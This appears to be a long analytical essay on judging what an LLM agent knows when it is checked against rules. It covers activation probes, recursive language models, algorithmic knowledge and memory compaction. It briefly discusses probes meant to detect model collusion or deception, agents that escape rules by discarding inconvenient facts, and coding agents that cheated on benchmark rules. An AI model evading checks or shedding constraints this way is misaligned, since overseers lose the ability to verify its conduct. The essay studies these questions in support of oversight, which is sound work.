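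Limiting the decoder makes it more likely that the model, rather than the decoder, extracted the fact, but this still tests only whether the activations contain the information. Interventions on the activations add evidence that the model uses it. Chalmers gives the example of a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. Using a probe, the researchers could read from the network's activations whether a square held a black or a white piece. When they changed the activations from "black" to "white" for one square, the network produced moves that suited a white piece there.

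By this standard, the evidence for LivesIn(Greg, Italy) is fairly good for Feng and colleagues' texts, because changing the tags changed the answers. Chalmers describes their method as suggestive but "highly regimented", because it finds only the kinds of fact the researchers chose beforehand. He adds that training a probe requires examples where the truth is already known, and these are much harder to get outside games and artificial texts.

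It makes more sense to ask whether the model can use the fact for related purposes, such as addressing a letter to Greg or working out his time zone, than whether the fact influenced the action under review. A checker could test for influence by changing the tag so that Greg goes with Leeds and rerunning the step in which the agent sent the form. If the agent still sends it, the fact about Italy made no difference to that action. But the rule forbids the agent to send the form despite knowing that Greg lives abroad, and an agent that disregards what it knows will often behave the same way without the knowledge. Requiring the knowledge to change the action would therefore excuse the agents it is most important to catch.

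Chalmers also distinguishes a proposition from the attitude a system takes to it, such as believing it, wanting it or supposing it for the sake of argument. Probes for facts do not obviously distinguish between these attitudes. If a manager writes "Suppose Greg lives in Italy; what would we owe him?", a probe might well find an association between Greg and Italy in the activations, even though the agent has no information about where he lives.

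### The small part of the activations that a model can report

*Still no lie detector for LLMs* lists unreliable self-reporting among the problems in measuring what a language model believes. This is a problem for the obvious test of what a model can report, which is to ask it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked inside the model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, for what it could report, whether or not anyone asks. For each token in the vocabulary, they computed a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. They averaged over a thousand prompts so that each direction reflects a general readiness to say the word, not the word's role in one text. They call the method the Jacobian lens, and the part of the activations made up of a few of these directions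 the J-space.

In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model said "Rugby".

They then split the model's representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside typically accounted for 6–7% of the variation. Swapping that part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest, even though they scaled both changes to the same size. When they held the relevant J-space values fixed, changing the rest no longer affected the answer. So most of what a probe could decode about a concept may have little influence on what the model can report.

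In another experiment, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked only to continue the passage, it correctly chose "unacceptable", but the word "adjective" never appeared among the lens's leading words. When asked which part of speech would come next, the model answered "adjective", and related words appeared in the lens while it processed the same passage. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model used the property in both cases but made its name available for report only when the question required it.

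This complicates the usual advice to ask an agent what it knew, because the question can cause the model to put into words something that was not available in that form when it acted. A checker should therefore take the lens reading from the original step, before anyone asks.

Gurnee and colleagues say that the lens captures the reportable part only approximately, and its basic version finds only concepts that match a single token. It returns a list of words, so "Greg" and "Italy" could both appear without showing that Greg lives in Italy. Words can also appear for other reasons. For example, a concept appeared more often when the model was told to ignore it than when the instructions did not mention it.

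### From short texts to an agent's transcript

These experiments mostly use short passages about a few people or objects, whereas an agent may have dozens of tool results in its context when it acts. Gurnee and colleagues give one example closer to an agent's work, in which the lens showed Sonnet 4.5 identifying suspicious search results as an attempt to plant instructions in its prompt. This suggests that some readings still work on realistic tool output, but an error rate can't be estimated from one example.

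The forum post *What happens when a collusion probe only finds a thin signal* describes a test of whether linear probes can detect, before the final output shows it, that a model has instructions to collude. The test used several models working in sequence. Earlier probes had distinguished honest from deceptive responses, but the post notes that probing might not work for collusion, which develops over many steps. As the title indicates, the signal was thin. The test was for a general condition, and detecting one fact among hundreds, such as where Greg lives, may be harder.

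In long texts, what a probe finds may also depend on which token it reads. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B on texts about objects in boxes. At the final token, just before the model answers, the activations did not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes. The model might still find the contents of one box when asked about it, by drawing on activations at earlier tokens. A probe at the last token before a tool call could miss a fact for the same reason. According to the paper, a probe that always answers "not present" can also look accurate, because most objects are absent from any given box.

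### What a verifier can conclude from each result

If a well-tested probe finds LivesIn(Greg, Italy) just before the agent sends the form, the verifier can conclude that the fact had probably reached the model in time. This is evidence against the excuse that the scaffold had cut the sentence off or added it too late. To check that the reading came from the file, and not from something the model associates with Greg's name, the verifier can change "Italy" to "Peru" in the file and see whether the probe then finds LivesIn(Greg, Peru).

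The result does not show that Greg lives in Italy, because the probe would give the same reading if the file were wrong. It also does not show whether the model could act on the fact or report it. If interventions in similar transcripts show that the model uses this kind of representation, the verifier has a good case that the agent knew, even if the context is not counted as part of the agent.

A negative result is weaker, especially when the prompt plainly states the fact. As an illustration, suppose the verifier starts out 95% confident that the model represented where Greg lives in a usable form. Suppose also that the probe detects such facts 90% of the time when the model has represented them, and wrongly reports them 10% of the time when it has not. The odds that the model represented the fact begin at 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. A positive result multiplies them by 0.9/0.1, and a negative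 result by 0.1/0.9:

After a positive result, the odds are 19 × 9 = 171 to 1, or about 99% confidence. After a negative result, they are 19 ÷ 9 ≈ 2.1 to 1, or about 68% confidence.

Even with this rather good probe, the verifier should think the model more likely than not had the fact. The error rates must also be measured on transcripts like the one under review, since a probe that works on two-person stories may fail on a long staff file. The verifier can strengthen a negative result by trying other layers and tokens, using a moderately more powerful probe with proper controls, and showing that the same probe detects the fact in similar runs where the model demonstrably uses it.

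If the developer has defined knowledge by what is in the context, the agent counts as knowing the fact whatever the probe finds, because the sentence was in the prompt. If the definition requires a usable representation, the verifier can also test the agent without a probe, by changing "Italy" to "Leeds" in the saved prompt and asking the agent to address a letter to Greg. If the address changes to match, the model could use the sentence, and the probe missed the representation.

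## A document kept in a program variable that the model never reads in full

If the sentence "Greg lives in Italy" is in a model's context, the model processes it, even if its later activations don't carry the fact. But some newer agents keep most of the prompt out of the model's context. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) stored the user's whole prompt as a variable in a Python session and had the model write code to examine it. Such an agent can answer questions about a document that no model has read in full, so a checker who searches the main model's context may learn little about what the agent knew.

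### How a recursive language model works

From the outside, a recursive language model works like an ordinary one, taking a prompt and returning a reply. Inside, a scaffold runs a loop around the main model:

1. The scaffold starts a Python session, stores the prompt there as a variable, and adds a function that lets code call a language model on any piece of text.
2. It gives the main model a short description of the prompt, such as its length, its opening words and how to access parts of it.
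3. The main model writes code, and the session runs it. The code can search the prompt, cut it into pieces, pass pieces to the language-model function, and save the results in new variables.
4. The scaffold adds the code to the main model's context, with a short description of whatever the code printed.
5. If the code has set a variable called Final, the scaffold returns its contents to the user. Otherwise, the loop goes back to step 3.

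Zhang and colleagues call the shortening in step 4 essential because it forces the main model to rely on variables for long texts. In their implementation, the model receives printed text up to a cut-off and can also write the final answer itself.

Because of step 5, the main model may never process most of its own answer. In one run, the code assembled a list of 10,731 pairs of user numbers, printed the total and the first five pairs, and returned the whole list. The other 10,726 pairs went to the user without entering the main model's context.

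A call to the language-model function, or sub-call, starts with a fresh context that contains only the text the code passes to it. Its answer goes into the Python session, and the main model receives the answer only if the code prints it. With one level of sub-calls, each is an ordinary call to a language model, but with more levels a sub-call can run the whole loop itself, with its own session and further sub-calls.

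### What the tasks required

Zhang and colleagues tested the design with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for sub-calls. Three of their tasks make different demands on the text:

- BrowseComp-Plus has 150 questions, each with 1,000 documents that together contain 6–11 million tokens. The agent has to combine information from several of the documents.
- OOLONG gives the agent a long list of general-knowledge questions, about 131,000 tokens in all. The agent has to work out what type of answer each question needs, such as a place or a number, and then compare how common the types are. Nearly every line matters.
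- OOLONG-Pairs uses a shorter list of about 32,000 tokens, with a user number on each line. It asks for every pair of users who meet some condition, such as both having asked about a place or a number. Nearly every pair of lines matters.

The table gives scores out of 100. For OOLONG-Pairs, the score falls if the list omits correct pairs or includes wrong ones.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
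|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 (input over the limit) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent, with the text in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, code but no sub-calls | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive model, one level of sub-calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive model, three levels of sub-calls | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 accepts 272,000 tokens, so the documents in BrowseComp-Plus don't fit in its context. OpenCode, an existing coding agent, got the best result on that task. It scored 94.0 when the documents were in a file and 0.0 when it received them as its prompt. Keeping the text outside the context and searching it with code seems to be enough for finding a few relevant documents.

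GPT-5 scored only 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs even though the text fits easily into its context, presumably because the task requires many comparisons and a long answer. On OOLONG, code without sub-calls did worse than GPT-5 alone. Ordinary code can't interpret the meaning of a question, and Zhang and colleagues found that agents without sub-calls had to rely on keywords.

The benefit of deeper levels is less certain. OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 queries. When Qwen3-Coder replaced GPT-5, the score was 17.3 without sub-calls, 23.1 with one level and 21.1 with three. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Qwen3-Coder's frequent coding errors, which also occur inside its sub-calls.

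Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, report that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex have adopted similar features. They also trained a 27-billion-parameter model for this loop, which raised its average score on eight benchmarks from 46.1 to 58.5. The share of runs in which the model made at least one sub-call rose from 43% to 97%. Two models in the same scaffold can therefore process the same document in different parts of the system.

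### Where a fact can end up

One of GPT-5's runs on BrowseComp-Plus shows how little of a document collection may reach any model. The question described a town festival named after a fish stew and asked who won its beauty pageant in a certain year. The collection had 1,000 documents, totaling 8.3 million tokens.

The main model first wrote code to search all the documents for nine words and phrases. Some were names of dishes and places that the question didn't mention, so they must have come from the model's training. The code printed at most five short passages for each search term. One passage looked promising, so the main model's code passed the source document to a sub-call, which named the winner as Maria Dalmacio. The code saved and printed this answer. The main model checked it with two more sub-calls and then returned the name, which was correct.

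By the end of the run, the information in the documents was in different places:

- The winner's name was in the main model's context, and so presumably in its activations.
- Most of the article about the festival had been only in the activations of sub-calls.
- Nearly all of the other documents had been in no model's activations, because only the search code had processed them.

A probe on the main model might find the winner's name, but not a detail that only a sub-call had processed. No probe on any model could find a fact that only code had processed. The pairs in OOLONG-Pairs are often such facts, because sub-calls classify each question by type and code then combines the results into thousands of pairs that no model processes.

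Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, have a useful notation for this separation, although their design has no Python session. Let x be the complete record of a run, including the work of every sub-call, and let Π(x) be the part that the model receives at its next step. To cover a recursive language model with a session, x must also include the variables. If two runs have records x and x′ such that

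Π(x) = Π(x′),

then the model's next output has the same probabilities in both, however much the records differ elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues argue that hiding information this way can help a model learn. In their experiments, accuracy fell sharply for models that received the complete record once records were modestly longer than those in training, while models with isolated contexts stayed accurate on much longer ones. They think a model with the complete record can learn shortcuts from text outside its current subtask. If this holds more widely, developers will have a good reason, besides cost, to keep facts out of the main model's context.

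### Two account numbers that the code never prints

A short program is enough to show how an agent can act on a fact that no model has represented. Suppose an agent that pays invoices has a 900-page supplier archive in a variable, and the main model writes this code:

```
a = account_number(archive, "contract")
b = account_number(archive, "invoice 114")
same = (a == b)
if same:
    pay(114)
else:
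    block(114)
print("Finished")
```

The function `account_number` finds a number by its position on a standard form and makes no sub-calls. The account number is 20417735 in the contract but 20471735 in the invoice, so the code blocks the payment and prints "Finished". If the numbers had matched, it would have made the payment and printed the same word.

Let φ be "the two account numbers differ".

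| What counts as the local state | Run where the numbers differ | Run where they match | K φ when they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model's context | The code, "Finished" | The code, "Finished" | False |
| Context and variables | `same` is false | `same` is true | True |

Suppose the agent has a rule to pay an invoice only if it knows that the account numbers match. In the run where they match, the code pays the invoice. If the local state is the main model's context, the agent has paid without knowing that the numbers match, so it has broken the rule. This conclusion seems wrong, because the system checked what the developer wanted it to check.

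By Moses's theorem, an agent must know any necessary condition for its action, but only if its local state determines whether it acts. Here the main model's context is the same whether or not the payment happens, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model knows the numbers match. If the local state also includes the variables, it does determine the payment, and the agent knows that the numbers match whenever it pays.

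A checker who wants to treat the payment as the agent's action should therefore put the variables inside the boundary. The checker could instead treat running the code, which the main model did in both runs, as that model's action. The checker would then need to ask whether the model knew that the code would pay only if the numbers matched.

### Knowing every consequence of an archive

Including the variables in the local state creates another difficulty, because the archive is one of them. K φ then holds for every φ that follows from its 900 pages, including conclusions that would take an accountant months to reach. This is an instance of the problem of logical omniscience. Under the standard definition, an agent knows every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it knows.

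In *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994), Halpern, Moses and Vardi accept this for many kinds of analysis, because K φ is knowledge that an outside observer ascribes to the agent. But they point out that an agent must be able to compute its knowledge to act on it. They call K φ implicit knowledge and add a form of explicit knowledge called algorithmic knowledge.

They divide the agent's local state into a pair (A, ℓ), where A is the algorithm it uses to work out what it knows and ℓ is the rest of its local state, which serves as data. For a fact φ, the algorithm answers "Yes", "No" or "?". "No" means that the agent does not know φ, which is different from φ being false. "?" means that the agent cannot work out whether it knows φ. Then:

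The agent algorithmically knows φ at (r, t), written X φ, if and only if A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes", where (A, ℓ) is its local state at (r, t).

This definition avoids logical omniscience. An agent can algorithmically know that a supplier is in Bristol and that suppliers in Bristol need a particular form, but not algorithmically know that this supplier needs the form, because its algorithm might never combine the two facts.

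Halpern and colleagues put A in the local state because it isn't enough that some algorithm would give the right answer. Suppose one program always answers "Yes" and another always answers "No". At any moment, one of them gives the right answer about whether the agent knows φ, and the agent could run either. But the agent can't work out what it knows unless it knows which program to use. Similarly, a language-model agent could write a program to print any given account number, and one such program would print the right one, but this doesn't mean that the agent knows the number.

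The definition doesn't guarantee that the algorithm is right, so X φ is, strictly speaking, a kind of belief. Halpern and colleagues call an algorithm sound if it answers "Yes" only when K φ is true and "No" only when K φ is false. If A is sound, X φ implies K φ, so φ is true.

In a language-model agent, it seems natural to treat the model's weights as part of A. This gives the weights a role they lack in K φ, where weights that are the same in every run add no knowledge. Two agents can have the same documents and still algorithmically know different things because their models process the documents differently. Halpern and colleagues make the same point about blackjack, where a novice and an expert may have the same information about the cards but use very different algorithms.

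### An encrypted file

Halpern and colleagues use encryption to show how far implicit and algorithmic knowledge can differ. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but someone without the secret key may need enormous computing power to recover it.

A toy version makes this easier to check. Suppose the supplier archive contains a branch number m between 0 and 3232 in encrypted form. The encrypted number c is the remainder after dividing m¹⁷ by 3233, written

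c = m¹⁷ mod 3233.

The archive gives c as 2790, and only m = 65 produces that value. If every run uses the same encryption rule, the branch number is 65 in every situation where the agent has this local state. The agent therefore implicitly knows that the branch number is 65, whether or not it has the key.

For most practical purposes this is the wrong answer, since people encrypt files so that someone can hold them without learning what they contain. Algorithmic knowledge gives a better answer. An agent with the key can recover 65 by a short calculation, so its algorithm returns "Yes". If the agent doesn't have the key and the numbers are realistically large, any method it has would take far too long, so the algorithm returns "?".

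The toy numbers are small enough that a program could try all 3,233 possibilities almost instantly. An agent that can run code would algorithmically know the branch number even without the key. So whether an agent algorithmically knows the number depends on how much computing the algorithm may do as well as on whether the agent has the key.

Halpern and colleagues note that the key could be part of the data or part of the algorithm, depending on the application. For a language-model agent, a key in a program variable looks like data, while a key built into a decryption tool looks like part of the algorithm. Someone who inspected only the agent's files would miss the key in the tool and might wrongly conclude that the agent could not open the archive.

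Pucella, in *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, makes the algorithm easier to inspect by defining it through a list of rules. A simplified version of his main rule for encryption is:

has the key, has the locked item ▷ has the item

Suppose an agent has a locked file, a locked email that contains the key to the file, and the key to the email. It can read the file by applying the rule twice, first to the email and then to the file. Without the key to the email, it can't apply the rule at all, and no other rule lets it guess. A checker can therefore use a short list of rules and a record of what the agent has received to work out what the agent explicitly knows.

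Pucella also explains why one specification may need both implicit and explicit knowledge. A designer might require that Alice knows an eavesdropper cannot compute a secret. Alice's knowledge is implicit because it describes what the design guarantees, but the eavesdropper's ability to compute the secret is a matter of explicit knowledge.

### Asking the agent about each fact

Algorithmic knowledge depends on whether a given procedure would produce a fact, not on where the fact is. The table applies three procedures to facts from the examples above. In the first, the main model answers from its context alone. In the second, it can also print results that earlier code has saved. In the third, it can also process the documents again with new code and sub-calls.

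| Fact | Where it was processed | Context alone | With saved results | With the documents again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who won the pageant | Main model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The type of a question in OOLONG-Pairs | Sub-call, which saved its answer | ? | Yes | Yes |
| A detail in the festival article that no sub-call returned | Sub-call | ? | ? | Probably yes |
| That the account numbers differ | Code alone | ? | Yes | Yes |

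A sub-call could have answered a question about the festival article from its own context while it was running. Whether the whole system knew the detail at that time depends on how one combines the information that the separate models hold.

The agent can thus produce a fact that never reached any activations more easily than one that did. The result of comparing the account numbers is stored in a variable, while the detail from the article was lost with the sub-call's context.

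The choice of procedure can also change the conclusion about a single run. In one attempt at OOLONG-Pairs, Qwen3-Coder's code built the list of pairs and saved it in a variable. Zhang and colleagues judge that the model had found the answer by then, if its sub-calls had sorted the questions correctly. But Qwen3-Coder kept redoing the work and then wrote an answer of its own, which was wrong. A checker who printed the variable could conclude that the agent knew the pairs, while one who relied on the main model's reply would conclude that it didn't.

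*Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) extends the definition to algorithms that can consult things outside the local state, such as a sensor that measures a robot's distance from a wall. This suits agents that look things up, but it allows algorithmic knowledge without implicit knowledge. Suppose the invoice agent's local state is the main model's context, but its algorithm may print the variable `same`. When the account numbers differ, X φ is true and K φ is false. The algorithm gives the right answer but isn't formally sound, because soundness requires K φ to hold for the same local state. A checker can avoid this by including in the local state everything the algorithm is allowed to read.

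Sub-calls raise a further problem because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Halpern and Pucella treat the results of a randomised algorithm's random choices as an extra input, so that each run has a definite answer. They also show that a "Yes" from an algorithm that sometimes errs is only evidence for φ. Even if the algorithm is very reliable, φ may remain improbable if it was improbable enough beforehand.

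The comparison `a == b` involves no such randomness, although `account_number` might have found the wrong numbers. A fact that only code has processed can therefore be better supported than one a model has represented. A checker applying a rule about payments would have little reason to prefer the fact in the model's activations.

### Facts that nobody asked about

The main objection to algorithmic knowledge is that it counts too much as knowledge. X φ depends on what the algorithm would answer if someone asked, so it can be true when nobody has asked and the agent has never considered φ. If the algorithm may search the whole archive and make sub-calls, the invoice agent algorithmically knows almost anything a search could find, even while it is working on something else.

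In *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, Kubono and Tojo (2025) describe someone who knows the colour of her phone but isn't thinking about it while she reads a cookbook. They call this knowledge implicit until something, such as a question, draws her attention to it. But she has algorithmic knowledge of the colour the whole time, provided her algorithm would answer "Yes" if asked.

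Kubono and Tojo require an agent to be aware of a proposition, meaning able to refer to it or consider it at the time, before the agent can know it explicitly. In an earlier logic, Fagin and Halpern defined explicit knowledge as implicit knowledge plus awareness. Kubono and Tojo object that this definition is still too broad. They describe two students who are asked whether an angle is 30 degrees. Both have learned all the theorems needed for the proof, but one student isn't aware of one of them during the exam and can't finish. That student is aware of the proposition that the angle is 30 degrees and implicitly knows it, so under the earlier definition the student explicitly knows the answer despite being unable to complete the proof.

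The same thing can happen with the invoice agent. If a user asks whether the account numbers differ, the question puts φ into the main model's context. If the variables are inside the boundary, the agent also knows φ implicitly, so under the earlier definition it would know φ explicitly before it has run any code to answer the question. It would not under Kubono and Tojo's own definition, which requires the agent to be aware of everything it needs for the inference.

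Their definition is closer to what the main model can output from its context, but it leaves out limits on computation. They mention a chess player who knows all the rules and still misses a winning move, and say their logic isn't meant to cover such cases. The definition therefore helps little with the encrypted file, where the agent may be aware of everything relevant and lack only the time to finish the calculation.

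A defender of algorithmic knowledge can reply that the person who writes a rule can also specify the procedure and a limit on the resources it uses. Halpern and colleagues require the algorithm to finish within one round, a unit of activity that the modeller chooses, and divide longer computations among several rounds. Pucella suggests considering only sets of rules that an efficient algorithm can apply. A developer could say, for example, that the invoice agent knows a fact if the main model can establish it from the saved state by running code once, without sub-calls.

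The developer can also limit which facts count. Halpern and colleagues point out that a program needs answers only for the facts it tests. For example, a sender waiting for an acknowledgement normally ignores other evidence that its message has arrived, such as a message from a third process. When designers say the sender stops "once it knows", they often mean once the acknowledgement arrives. Similarly, a rule for the invoice agent could refer to the result of the account comparison, not to everything that follows from the archive.

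It is harder to choose a unit for limiting the resources the agent may use. The number of sub-calls isn't a good measure across models, because on a single simple task GPT-5 made about ten and Qwen3-Coder made hundreds or thousands. Money may be better. The run that found the pageant winner cost about 8 cents, so under a limit of 10 cents the agent would count as knowing the winner before it had searched anything, but under a limit of 1 cent it would not. The formal theory doesn't determine the right limit, which depends on how much checking the developer can reasonably expect before the agent acts.

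Even with a limit, the agent still counts as knowing any fact that it could find with little computation, even if it never looked for it. This seems acceptable for a rule against paying the wrong account, because the developer would probably want the rule to apply if one line of code would have revealed the error. It is less acceptable for a rule against saying things the agent knows to be false, because an agent that makes a false statement without looking up the facts is careless but not dishonest. For that rule, the developer could count as knowledge only the results that the agent's code or sub-calls have already computed and saved. The difference between the account numbers would count, because the code saved the result of the comparison before it blocked the payment, but a fact in a document that the agent had never searched would not.

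## A stored fact that was summarised away or never retrieved

An agent can lose a fact that its model has already processed. During a long task the context fills up, and the scaffold makes room by replacing earlier text with a shorter summary, which is called compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, report that scaffolds usually do this when the context is 90–95% full, although *Slipstream* (2026) describes agents compacting well before that point. One reason to compact early is that models become less accurate as the context grows, even when it still contains everything they need.

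Suppose Maya asks an agent to organise a week-long conference. On the first day, she pastes in an email for the agent to polish, and the email mentions that she is allergic to peanuts. The agent notes the allergy in its memory store. Compaction later removes the email from the context, and the summary doesn't mention the allergy. On the fifth day, Maya asks for a Thai dinner, and the agent searches its store before ordering. The agent has a rule not to order a meal if it knows the user is allergic to an ingredient.

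### The allergy at each step

Let φ be "Maya is allergic to peanuts". The table shows whether K φ holds for three choices of local state: the current context, the current context together with the store, and everything that has ever been in the agent's context. The third is the local state under perfect recall, where the agent never loses information it once had. Assume that Maya's email is accurate and that the note would not exist if she had no allergy.

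| Step | Perfect recall | Context alone | Context and store |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has not yet read the email | No | No | No |
| It reads the email | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It writes the note | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compaction removes the email | Yes | No | Yes |
| It orders dinner, and the search finds the note | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It orders dinner, and the search misses the note | Yes | No | Yes |
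| It orders dinner, but it never wrote the note | Yes | No | No |

Suppose the search misses the note and the agent orders pad thai from a menu that lists peanuts. The agent has broken the rule if we assume perfect recall or count the store as part of its local state, but not if its local state is only the context. If the agent never wrote the note, it has broken the rule only if we assume perfect recall.

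Some memory systems separate these three things in software. *Verifiable Memory* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a long-term store, an active context and a full history of the current task, from which it can restore earlier passages. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes the value available in an agent's history, the value retained in storage and the value realised through use.

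### What perfect recall guarantees

If an agent with perfect recall knows φ, it will keep knowing φ as long as φ stays true. The proof takes three steps.

1. Suppose the agent knows φ at (r, t), and consider a later moment (r, u) in the same run.
2. Take any (r′, u′) where the agent has the same local state as at (r, u). That state contains the agent's earlier states, so r′ passed through a moment when the local state was the same as at (r, t).
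3. φ was true at that moment, because the agent knew φ at (r, t). Since φ never stops being true, it is also true at (r′, u′).

Compaction breaks the second step. Afterwards, Maya's agent may have the same context as an agent whose user has no allergy.

Whether the two contexts match depends on the summary. Suppose it records that the agent turned down a satay restaurant on Monday, and the agent would have booked that restaurant if Maya had no allergy. The contexts then differ, so K φ still holds from the context alone, although the summary never mentions peanuts. The model is unlikely to work out the allergy from this clue, so algorithmic knowledge, which counts only what the agent can produce, gives a more sensible result.

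A good reason to judge an agent as if it had perfect recall is that it could otherwise escape a rule by discarding an inconvenient fact. In some designs the model does choose what to discard. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pensieve Paradigm*, trained models to read a passage, write a note about it and then delete the passage from their context. They removed training examples in which the teacher model had failed to delete text in time. In ordinary compaction, too, the model that performs the task usually writes the summary.

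If we assume perfect recall, we can end up blaming an agent for ignoring text that no longer exists anywhere in the system. A developer may do better to write a separate rule about records, such as "include every allergy in each summary". A checker can test that rule by reading the summaries, without deciding what the agent knew when it placed the order.

### Two facts that are never in the context together

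Forgetting matters in a different way when a decision needs two facts at once. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, describe the state of a scaffold at one step as

s = (C, M, π, D),

where C is the context window, M is the contents of the memory store, π is a list of on/off settings called policy flags, and D is the set of retrieved documents that the scaffold is currently supplying to the model. Their subject is identity. They ask whether items such as an agent's name, role and constraints are all active when it acts. They report no experiments, and applying their model to knowledge is an inference.

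They consider a window of consecutive steps. Items "occur" in the window if each is active at some step, and they are "co-instantiated" if all are active at the same step. If ◇p means that p holds at some step in the window, then

◇(p ∧ q) implies ◇p ∧ ◇q, but ◇p ∧ ◇q does not imply ◇(p ∧ q).

A counterexample needs only two steps. If p holds only at step 1 and q only at step 2, each holds at some step, but they never hold together. If the steps keep alternating this way, every window of two steps contains both items, but the agent fails any task that needs both at once.

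The same pattern can occur with Maya's dinner. At step 1, the context contains her email. Compaction then removes the email. At step 2, the context contains the menu, which lists peanuts in the satay sauce, but the agent has not retrieved its note.

| What the agent knows from its context | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maya is allergic to peanuts | Yes | No |
| The satay sauce contains peanuts | No | Yes |
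| The satay sauce is dangerous for Maya | No | No |

By the definition of K φ, an agent that knows two facts at the same step also knows whatever follows from them. This agent knew both premises, but at different steps, so it never knew the conclusion. It would have known the conclusion at step 2 if it had perfect recall or if its local state included the store. A tester who asked about the allergy at step 1 and the sauce at step 2 would get two correct answers and might wrongly conclude that the agent could order safely.

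Perrier and Bennett propose measuring the share of windows in which all the items are co-instantiated. This measure can be too generous for a rule about an action, because the email and the menu might have been in the context together an hour before the agent ordered. A checker can avoid this by using a window that covers only the step at which the agent placed the order.

The paper also leaves some doubt about whether a stored note is active. By its definition, a condition on memory is active if the required entry is in the store. But in its worked example, privacy information that exists only in the store is not active, because the scaffold has not retrieved it for the model. Maya's note and the menu are therefore active together at step 2 under the definition, but not under the example. Someone applying the paper's model to knowledge still has to choose a boundary.

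### What summaries leave out

Salle and colleagues measured how often compaction removes instructions. They had coding agents in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, rebuild programs without their source code. The first message gave three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. Each time the context reached a set size, the agent's model summarised the work so far, and the scaffold continued from the summary. Another model checked which rules the summary still contained.

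On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, even though the models had explicit instructions to include constraints that should persist. Each summary draws on the one before, so an omitted rule stays lost. If every summary had lost the same share of the surviving rules as the first, the tenth would have omitted about 2.9. The actual loss was slower, probably because the models differed. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules on average, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

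The experiment doesn't show that agents broke the rules because they had lost them. Where agents cheated, they had started before the first compaction.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary dropped 19% of them according to one judging model and 24.5% according to another. It dropped only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that agents can recover the requirements from their own files, while the other instructions often exist only in the conversation. An allergy seems more like the instructions that summaries tend to lose, because a half-finished conference plan may contain no trace of it.

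These rates depend heavily on the test. Salle and colleagues report that in earlier work by Wang and colleagues, only about 17% of user constraints survived compaction. Wang and colleagues mostly tested open-weight models and simulated compaction by cutting each history at 100,000 tokens.

In one condition, Salle and colleagues had the scaffold save the full context to a file before each compaction and include the file's location in the summary. If the file is inside the agent's boundary, the agent has lost no knowledge. But the saved copies did not clearly improve performance on any of the three benchmarks. On a test of reproducing research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.24 with them and 0.38 without. The scores measure task success, so we can't tell from them whether agents used the files to recover lost rules.

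Keeping facts in the context works better when there are few of them. In the trip-planning task Khan and Lipizzi used, older messages dropped out of the context, and agents without a memory store recalled none of five facts. Warning them that messages would disappear made no difference. When the instructions told them to restate every fact at the end of each reply, they recalled all five in all 20 runs, but this made every reply longer.

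*The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) describes a similar remedy called pinning, in which the scaffold copies chosen documents word for word into the context after each compaction. In the paper's example, someone tells a chatbot about a gambling problem and then discusses sport for four hours. A summary of the conversation may omit the gambling problem, so the chatbot later offers betting tips. Pinning the disclosure would prevent this, but a person or the agent has to recognise its importance before compaction removes it.

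### When the fact stays in the store

Even if the store contains Maya's note, the agent still has to find it. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) distinguishes retrieval failures, where the system doesn't supply enough information to answer a question, from utilisation failures, where the model receives a relevant memory but answers wrongly.

A search can also return a vague version of a fact. *MemFail* (2026) gives an example in which a memory system received the fact that Amara writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The store contained enough to recover this condition, but the search returned a note that she wrote them "only during certain visits to places". When asked whether she would write one from a distant resort, the model answered "Maybe". In the same way, if a search returned only "Maya avoids certain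 foods", the agent would not know from its context that peanuts were the problem.

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested 16 systems on a problem very like Maya's. In one example, a user mentions a peanut allergy in an email they want polished, and the system later recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts. They gave each system 1,000 invented preferences and health details. For each one, they asked the system about it directly and separately set a task where it mattered but wasn't mentioned in the prompt. Even the best systems acted on no more than about two-thirds of the preferences they could recall.

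Agents using Mem0, a memory system that extracts short facts from conversations, recalled 97.7% of preferences that users had stated outright but only 30.9% of those that had come up in passing, as Maya's allergy did.

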